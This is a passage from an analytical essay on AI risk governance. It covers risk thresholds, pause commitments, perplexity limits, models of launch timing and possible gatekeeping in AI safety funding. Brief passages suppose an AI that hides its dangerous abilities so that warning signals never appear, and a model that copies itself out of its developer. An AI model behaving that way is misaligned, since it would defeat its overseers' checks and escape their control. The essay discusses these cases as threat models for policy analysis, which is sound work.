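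| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| HSE criterion for an industrial site | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |

The thresholds in SB 53 and HSE's guidance use almost the same number of victims, but only HSE's includes a frequency. A Californian developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such an accident could argue that the risk is not "material", and the definition contains no figure to settle the argument. The rules have adopted the idea of a threshold but left out the probability that an outsider would need to check whether a company has crossed it.

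### Pauses and perplexity in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. One reasonable argument for this is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals, but every company can make that argument. Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The decision also fits poorly with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed and which has no exception for competition.

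A limit that binds all the leading companies would avoid this problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed one in November, with perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits would rise in steps and that a lab would need safeguards in place before each step.

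Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model chose among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Labs could all run the same test on the same unpublished text, which would give them a common scale that their present thresholds lack.

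Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That objection is serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep making its model more dangerous.

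Perplexity is also a less direct indicator of harm than the capability thresholds it would supplement. Someone would have to work out which abilities come with a given perplexity, and then how much harm those abilities would cause. The proposal might slow the race, but "adequate safeguards" would still need a definition, which would have to include a limit on risk.

### Whether the estimates could bear the weight

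The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough to apply them. AI has caused few large accidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. Risk estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of more than three million, far too much for an ordinary limit to settle whether a company should proceed.

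Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of this problem. Showing from experience alone that fuel melts less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a melt, so they had to rely on risk models too. In 1979 the NRC's advisers admitted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but still thought numbers would give that judgement a yardstick. Unlike AI risk modellers, nuclear regulators had failure rates for pumps and valves. The precedent supports using rough numbers to inform decisions about AI, as Koessler and colleagues propose, but not a rule that automatically approves any AI model whose estimated risk falls below the limit.

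Companies could also game the estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check them, or that separate outside assessors each estimate one step of an attack. Separate assessors make it harder for any one person to skew the result, but small biases still compound. If five assessors each underestimate their step by 20%, the overall estimate falls by about two-thirds. Capability thresholds can be gamed too, because a company can choose easy tests or make little effort to draw out what its model can do. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason for outside checks on both risk estimates and capability tests.

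Practitioners disagree about the method even where it is mature. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how industry uses the British criteria. HSE itself calls the criteria guidelines to interpret with common sense, not rigid benchmarks.

### Khlaaf's charge

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks AI companies are undermining existing risk limits, which she considers worse than failing to state a number. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that safety-critical and defence systems already have risk thresholds that society accepts, and that these grew out of Cold War nuclear risk analyses. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean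 replacing established methods and terms with vague ones, and justifying looser limits by pointing to an arms race and speculative existential risks. As a result, they argue, private groups decide how much danger the public must accept.

The charge is strongest for the military systems that are the paper's main subject, and for any AI model built into a system that already has a risk limit. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours, and that limit still applies if the cockpit contains a language model. Testing alone could not show that the model complies, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers normally supplement testing by analysing the design, but they cannot yet do this for a neural network. Applying the established threshold would therefore keep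 such models out of flight-critical roles for now, which Khlaaf would presumably consider the right result.

"Weakened" is less accurate for general-purpose chatbots, because no regulator had set a limit for them. The charge also doesn't fit all AI safety organizations equally. Koessler and colleagues, who work at one, want governments to set the acceptable level of risk, and SaferAI proposes that regulators compare developers' estimates with limits fixed in advance. They and Khlaaf largely agree on who should choose the number.

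## Choosing when to proceed under deep uncertainty

A developer whose system exceeds a risk limit today might meet it after a few more years of safety research. But during those years, people would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Economists and philosophers have tried to use probabilities and values to calculate the best time to proceed. Researchers at RAND developed a different approach for deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values.

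### Build now or wait

Suppose building advanced AI now succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise ends in catastrophe (the figures are invented). Success now is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. Waiting raises the probability of success to 0.95, but success is worth less because it comes later. If it keeps 97% of its value, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92 and is the better choice. If it keeps only 93%, waiting is worth about 0.88 and building now is better. Waiting and building now are equally good when success keeps 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 94.7%, of its value, so waiting makes sense only if the delay destroys less than about 5% of the benefit.

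Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the system no safer. Suppose a delay would reveal for certain whether the system would fail, and never building it is worth 0.5. The developer then builds in the 90% of cases where the system is sound and stops in the rest. The expected value before discounting is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, the same as in the first case. Economists call the gain from waiting the option value of delay. It exists only if a launch is hard to undo and the developer would stop after a bad result.

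### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

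The left side is about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10. As people grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so the left side rises towards 10. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted |
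|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, and society should not start at all. Jones describes both risk figures as made up, so we cannot tell from the model which advice is right.

In the other model, the risk occurs once, at launch. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, or 29% if AI also halves the death rate. A longer life directly offsets the chance of an early death, whereas the value of extra consumption falls quickly. Neither model includes the option to delay, although Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

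### Learning before it is too late to switch back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study delay in adopting a new technology. Each sector of their model economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology has a 20% chance of being seriously harmful. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back.

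Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By Bayes's rule, the 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 such years and to 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Private firms bear only part of that damage, so they adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

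They assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as they often do with software, a few early trials would be worth some risk. A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a technology that stays the same, since we learn little about a far more capable successor from 20 safe years with one model.

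### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded, because rejuvenated people would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now. On these assumptions, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching if the chance of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42.

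Launching later is a third possibility. If safety work steadily reduces the risk, the best delay in years is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the extinction risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

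| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A short wait is enough when safety work is fast, but when the work is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is optimal under the formula, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

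In more elaborate versions, the best plan is usually to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the real system. One version adds safety tests, and the best plan becomes a rule for launching after good results and waiting after bad ones, rather than a fixed launch date.

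These results count only the interests of people alive today. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, replying in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he saw in the paper "abhorrent". The choice of whom to count affects the conclusion more than the arithmetic does. With the death rate Bostrom uses, the two-option case breaks even at a delay of about two years. If all future generations count equally, even a delay of decades loses almost none of the benefit, and waiting is better whenever it makes success noticeably more likely.

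Jones gets a result that seems to contradict this, but it comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. When the model gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer. A delayed launch would give those generations the same long lives at a lower risk.

The calculations are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported that his program had sometimes found a local optimum instead of the global one, and that with the corrected code, pausing did turn out to be optimal in some cases.

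### Robust decision making

Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to the early 1990s, when they worked separately at RAND on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. They could not forecast either with confidence, so they looked for actions that would do reasonably well whatever happened.

Analysts begin by asking the people involved for their goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties. A computer then simulates each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assuming that any one is most likely. A statistical search identifies the conditions in which a policy fails. The analysts use the results to improve the policy, often by adding signals at which the decision-maker would change course, and run the simulations again. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, call the underlying rule robust satisficing because it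 applies Herbert Simon's idea of "good enough" across many futures.

One common measure is regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy could achieve there. In this invented example, each cell gives a score out of 100, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control, rivals wait | AI is hard to control, rivals build | Worst regret |
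|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 (0) | 20 (70) | 30 (0) | 70 |
| Pause for ten years | 60 (40) | 90 (0) | 10 (20) | 40 |
| Build in stages, stop at set signals | 85 (15) | 75 (15) | 25 (5) | 15 |

Building in stages is not the best policy in any of the three futures, but its worst regret is by far the smallest, so it is the choice under the minimax regret rule. It also has the highest expected score if rivals are sure to wait and the chance that AI is easy to control is between about 38% and 79%. Two people at opposite ends of that range could agree on the policy while still disagreeing about that chance, which is useful because forecasters disagree so much about AI.

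### Applications to AI

A short search found one study that applies this method to AI policy. In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) simulated 81 combinations of incentives for and against automation in thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity, among other things. All the best combinations strongly rewarded improvements to work that machines already do. The study measures growth and inequality, so it does not help anyone decide whether to build a system that might cause a catastrophe.

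Others have proposed going further. *Rebooting AI governance*, a LessWrong post, recommended using methods for deep uncertainty in policy on AGI and superintelligence. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for computer models that explore thousands of scenarios and reported seeing none so far for AI governance. This is very little for a method more than thirty years old, and the search found no developer or government that has used it to decide when to build or release a frontier model.

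RAND itself mostly studies AGI by other means, such as its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 participants faced a pandemic started by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another crisis. Girven, a co-author of the pandemic report, says the simulations can help governments test their assumptions and design measures "that hold up under uncertainty". Robust decision making has the same aim, but the ten pandemic sessions explored one future in depth, so they can't show how a policy would do in the thousands of others.

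### Scenarios, forecasts and if-then commitments

AI safety researchers also write scenarios and make forecasts. A detailed scenario can reveal a problem planners had missed, but a policy that works in one scenario may fail if a single assumption changes. Forecasts supply the probabilities the timing models need, but forecasters disagree about those probabilities.

If-then commitments, such as the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, are closer to RAND's method because they are plans to change course at a set signal. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers of this kind, but objects that the triggers treat each hazard separately and cover only what one company will do. For example, they include no planned response to a model that copies itself out of the company but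 cannot improve itself. Stress-testing a commitment in many simulated futures is a way to find such gaps before a crisis.

### When a mistake is permanent

A water company that chooses a poor plan can build another reservoir, but a poor AI policy may do permanent damage. A plan to revise the policy at set signals works only if the signals appear before that happens. "Tolerable in most futures" is too weak a standard if the remaining futures include extinction, but no policy would meet a standard of survival in every future, because each one fails under some conceivable conditions.

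The timing models put a debatable value on extinction. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and concedes that many people disagree. An alternative to waiting is to make firms liable for harm afterwards. The economist Joshua Gans finds that this often works better than restricting a technology in advance, but nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe.

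### Who chooses the futures

Adding a future to the list can change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose the AI hides its dangerous abilities until the last stage, so the signals never appear. In this future, building now scores 5, pausing scores 70 and building in stages scores 10. The worst regret from building in stages rises from 15 to 60, so the ten-year pause, with a worst regret of 40, becomes the recommended policy.

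A reader of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the choice of futures is arbitrary. The writer replied that the objection was justified and that the field has methods for finding the relevant scenarios. Letting a computer vary the assumptions makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient case. But people still write the model and set the range of each assumption, and a model without deceptive AI will not produce the future that changed the advice here. Timing models are open to the same objection because people choose the probabilities, but with a table of futures, a critic can at least see which case is missing.

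### Waiting alone

Both approaches tend to imagine a single decision-maker. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if", and Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control over the timing. In the two-option case, suppose a less careful rival, with a 0.80 chance of success, may build first if the careful developer waits. Even with the milder discount, waiting is worth less than building now once the chance that the rival builds first exceeds about 18%. If the rival reasons the same way, both build early, although everyone would be better off if both waited.

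Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do harm. It might come too early to be useful, push the work into military or secret projects, or let better computer chips accumulate, so that progress jumps when it resumes. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months.

The case for coordination is therefore strong even for someone who accepts Bostrom's figures. Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a game and finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Mengesha is less hopeful, citing experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the danger point lay. Not knowing how others will respond also discourages cooperation, so Mengesha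 proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments file their if-then plans before a crisis, in a registry run by a public authority. Those that did not act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond. A national registry might bind companies in its own country, but it would need foreign governments' help to collect from a rival abroad.

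## Funding, publication and hiring as possible gates

No developer is known to have used robust decision making to decide when to release a frontier model. If the AI safety field keeps such methods out, its funding, publication and hiring decisions should show signs of it. The evidence could take three forms. Testimony is someone's account of exclusion. A correlation is a pattern, such as low funding for outsiders, that gatekeeping would produce but other causes could too. A documented rejection is a record of a submission or application and its refusal, ideally with reasons. Almost all the available evidence is testimony or correlation.

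### A community with its own career path

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four places where the community develops and spreads those ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

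One account of the AI safety field begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the field's online forums and takes a job building language models. A mid-career reactor engineer would be unlikely to enter the field this way. Hiring could therefore favour insiders even if nobody turned an engineer down.

The study describes this path but does not measure who it leaves out. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their work cannot show that AI safety is more closed than operations research, which also has its own journals, conferences and prizes.

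When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments, and nobody discussed the argument. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written it, and the third comment was about formatting. The readers may not have cared about outside criticism, but an excerpt posted without commentary also gave them little to respond to.

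Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how closely the early donors, founders and researchers were connected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Critics have called the resulting culture a "near-monoculture".

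Two details in this history suggest that the culture would not reject decision analysis. Only a minority of the people at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had backgrounds in technical AI research, so these organizations can hardly have insisted on conventional credentials. The culture also favoured systematic, quantitative calculation, which is what decision analysts offer. However, Campos and Schiff find that its philanthropy focuses unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems. That would put a method for analysing organizations, such as STPA, at a disadvantage regardless of who proposed it. Campos has worked in the sector as the founder of SaferAI, which built the quantified models of cyberattacks.

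### Complaints from inside the field

McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the community had made any big mistakes, eight said it was too insular. Some said it had dismissed AI ethics researchers or had too little contact with universities, and others complained about its jargon. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, said that many AI safety researchers misunderstand norms and values because they do not consult social scientists. None of the complaints McLean reports mentions operations research, decision analysis or risk management.

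Two interviewees came closer to describing a gate. One said that the field favours people already concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants. The other, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the field's insularity was deliberate. She recalled hearing people in the field complain that too many irrational newcomers were arriving. Both remarks are testimony, and neither identifies a rejected applicant. Most charities prefer to hire people who share their concerns, but in this field that preference could exclude a risk analyst who wants to estimate the danger before deciding how worried to be.

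The interviews probably understate some problems and overstate others. McLean asked about mistakes, which invites complaints, and chose people partly for their diversity of opinion. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticized it. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and McLean also selected for seniority. People who had tried and failed to enter the field were therefore unlikely to be included.

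Three interviewees said that the field had long underestimated public outreach and government policy as routes to safety. This could explain why the field took so little interest in regulators' methods. The bias is against the subject rather than against outsiders, because it would also have affected insiders who wanted to work on policy.

### Pressure on two critics

The most detailed testimony comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked at centres for research on existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticized the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian. Among other things, they argued that it failed to use insights from risk assessment in other fields.

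Cremer then wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She said the two authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

This testimony describes pressure but does not document a rejection. Cremer and Kemp published the paper, and the account does not report that any funder punished them. But people who fear losing a grant may drop a criticism before anyone has to refuse it, and this would leave no record. It is less clear how far the case applies to the older disciplines, because Cremer and Kemp attacked the field's moral outlook and some of its central figures, and an engineer who proposes a fault tree gives funders much less reason to take offence.

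### Collaboration between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics using co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences. More than 80% of collaborations were within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the communities.

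The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each group. If people chose co-authors at random, half of the pairs would be within a group if the two groups were the same size, and 82% would be if one group were nine times as large as the other. The concentration of links is stronger evidence of a divide, because it means contact between the groups depends on a few people.

Even so, this is a correlation. Ethics researchers also write mostly with one another, and the two groups differ in what they study as well as in whom they know. The study does not cover operations researchers or risk analysts, so it provides no direct evidence of how the field treats them.

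A broader definition of AI safety leads to different results. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic papers in November 2023 for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383 that aimed to make AI safer and had lessons beyond a single application.

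The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others covered attacks on AI systems, unsafe exploration and lack of monitoring. "Robust optimization", "Markov decision process" and "constraint violation" each appeared in the titles or abstracts of at least ten papers. Researchers were therefore publishing safety work with tools from operations research without needing approval from an existential-risk funder or forum.

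Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways. Their review supports the claim that such researchers exist, but it was not designed to test whether anyone excluded them. It left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the existential-risk community's work appears, and included few preprints. Its search term "robust" also brought in papers on ordinary accuracy, which many AI safety researchers would not count as safety work.

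### Few donors

The field has depended on a few donors. In 2017 Nick Beckstead managed the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected money from individual donors, while also working at Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the area. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, became another large source in 2022 but dissolved that year when his exchange went bankrupt. With so few funders, a single sceptical grantmaker can greatly reduce an applicant's chances. Concentrated funding makes gatekeeping easier, but it does not show that it happened.

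The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is the best test case, because Barrett and Baum ran it and had proposed using risk analysis on advanced AI. The figures below come from a late-2018 review of AI safety organizations by a donor who works in finance and writes as Larks.

| Organization | Main work | Spending or budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Forecasting and strategy | $90,000 spent in 2018 |
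| GCRI | Risk analysis and strategy | $140,000 spent in 2018 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Several kinds of catastrophe | About $1 million a year |
| MIRI | Mathematical research | $4.8 million planned for 2019 |

GCRI had far less money than MIRI. But AI Impacts, which had close ties to MIRI, spent even less than GCRI, so small budgets were not unique to risk analysts. GCRI's income also fell in 2017 when grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended, so part of its shortage had nothing to do with AI safety donors.

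### How a donor rated GCRI

Larks wrote annual reviews to help other donors choose, comparing each organization's output with its budget. In the 2017 review, Larks called GCRI's spending of about $117,000 "shockingly low considering their productivity", and made significant donations to GCRI and MIRI that year. In 2018 Larks judged that GCRI compared very well with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, given GCRI's much smaller budget, and donated again. Larks had friends at most of the organizations under review but none at GCRI, so personal ties do not explain the favourable rating.

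Larks also criticized particular papers in the reviews. Barrett had published a method for calculating the value of information about global catastrophes. Larks thought much of the paper was familiar and wished Barrett had applied the method more widely than to a few measures against nuclear war and comet impacts.

Another paper, by Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, modelled a disagreement between two experts on AI risk. The analysts gave each expert's view a probability of being correct and combined the two. Larks was puzzled by this last step because it seemed to guarantee that the answer would match the analysts' own opinion. For example, if one expert puts a risk at 80% and the other at 10%, an analyst who gives them equal weight gets 45%, but one who gives the first expert a weight of 10% gets 17%. This objection is to the method and would apply equally to a paper from MIRI.

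Adam Gleave, who won a 2017 lottery for the right to allocate a pool of donors' money, also gave some of it to GCRI. He recommended that GCRI publish less and concentrate on quality. GCRI told Larks that it had changed how it worked in response.

GCRI wanted $1.5 million for three years, which would have let its three main staff work full-time. It did receive money from within the field. Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* announced grants of $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $50,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Both came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. Together they were as much as GCRI had spent in all of 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page, the fund had provided nearly $450,000 by June 2022.

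This is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to fund risk analysts. It is compatible with a milder bias, in which donors gave GCRI enough to survive but too little to grow. A researcher with ties to the Cambridge and Oxford centres argued in 2017 that GCRI had never had the chance to "show what they can do". But the low funding could also reflect the complaint about quality, doubts about whether a small group would stay productive as it grew, or a preference for technical work. No funder is known to have published its reasons for giving GCRI less than it wanted, so the low funding alone does not establish bias.

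### Rules that can exclude without prejudice

Some of the rules Larks stated for the reviews would disadvantage an outside engineer, whatever Larks thought of engineers. One was that donors should judge organizations by their past output, and that new organizations should get most of their money from people who know them well. This protects donors from wasting money, but an engineer new to the field may not know anyone with money to give.

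Larks was also reluctant to credit work that makes current systems safer without addressing the larger problems, because it might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Safety engineering for existing products could easily count as such work. A funder who applied this rule would reject an engineer's proposal because of its possible effects, and should reject the same proposal from a well-connected insider.

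Larks described, and mostly followed, a convention of ignoring weak research instead of criticizing it, but worried that this left readers to find the flaws themselves. Under this convention, an author who hears nothing cannot tell whether readers found a flaw, disliked the source or never opened the paper. Silence is therefore poor evidence of gatekeeping, although an outsider could reasonably find it as discouraging as a refusal.

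Insiders also lost support under such rules. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results secret by default, and Larks, who had donated to it for many years, stopped because outsiders could no longer judge the work. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty froze fundraising and hiring at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, one of AI safety's founding institutions, and the institute closed in 2024. These restrictions by an established department are better documented than any exclusion of risk analysts by AI safety.

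### Outsiders who got in

Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, including the systems safety engineer who reported meeting scepticism from AI organizations. LessWrong's moderators do reject some posts by new users, and publish a list of them with reasons. Researchers could search that list directly for any documented rejections of proposals by engineers and risk analysts.

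Several outsiders also worked with or gained support from organizations beyond the forums. The UK AI Security Institute gave Bloomfield and Rushby a platform to criticize the field's safety cases. Heidy Khlaaf, now one of the sharpest critics of AI companies' safety methods, earlier worked with OpenAI on the safety evaluation of its code-writing model, Codex, and co-wrote a hazard analysis framework for such models. The Centre for the Governance of AI supported Mylius's study of STPA.

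Some people who resisted outside methods published their reasons. Shlegeris, for example, argued that safety cases suit aircraft better than adversaries, which is an objection to the method rather than to the engineers who proposed it.

These cases rule out a complete barrier, but they do not show how hard it was to get in, because successes are easier to find than failures. If 50 engineers had applied for fellowships and one had succeeded, the public record might contain only that one.

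### What operations researchers and risk analysts published

INFORMS is the leading professional society for operations research. In March 2025, it published an article on its role in the age of AI by 14 authors, including two former presidents of the society (INFORMS, 2025). One heading mentions "the risks", and the main risk the article describes is that AI will overshadow operations research and attract the investment, leaving the older discipline to stagnate.

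The article does consider some harm to the public, suggesting that optimization models include fairness constraints so that their decisions do not disadvantage already marginalized people. But it does not mention catastrophic risk from AI, although the heads of leading AI companies had signed a public warning about extinction almost two years earlier. INFORMS urges its members to work with two general AI societies but does not suggest contact with AI safety researchers.

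A single article cannot represent a whole profession. Tinglong Dai, one of its authors, also co-wrote *Assured Autonomy*, which appeared nine months later and does propose limits on autonomous AI. Still, the society's leading members chose freely what to say about AI, with no AI safety funder or moderator restricting them.

Journals in the older disciplines have published some relevant work. In 2017, *Decision Analysis*, an INFORMS journal, published Barrett's paper on the value of information. *Risk Analysis*, the journal of the Society for Risk Analysis, published a 2018 paper on dangerous information in biotechnology by a group that included researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute. It later published Baum's assessment of whether large language models could take over the world. Baum concluded that the models of the time fell well short of the abilities needed to do so, but that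 future ones might pose some risk.

GCRI's founders wrote two of these three papers, and researchers with ties to the existential-risk community wrote much of the third. The journals were open to the subject, since they published these papers, but the examples suggest that interest came mainly from people already working on catastrophe. A full search of both societies' journals and conference programmes might change that impression.

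It also matters whether operations researchers and risk analysts sent their proposals to places that AI safety researchers read. Barrett and Baum did so with their fault tree. Dai and colleagues wrote *Assured Autonomy* for operations researchers, and there is no sign that they offered it to an AI safety workshop or forum. There is no publicly known case of an AI safety venue refusing a proposal because its author was an operations researcher or risk analyst.

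Refusals are usually private, so some may have left no public record. Grantmakers and workshop organizers could check by comparing acceptance rates for applicants from these disciplines and from within AI safety, and by having reviewers score a sample of the proposals without seeing the names. If the outsiders' proposals scored as well but were accepted less often, that would be much stronger evidence of gatekeeping than anything now public.
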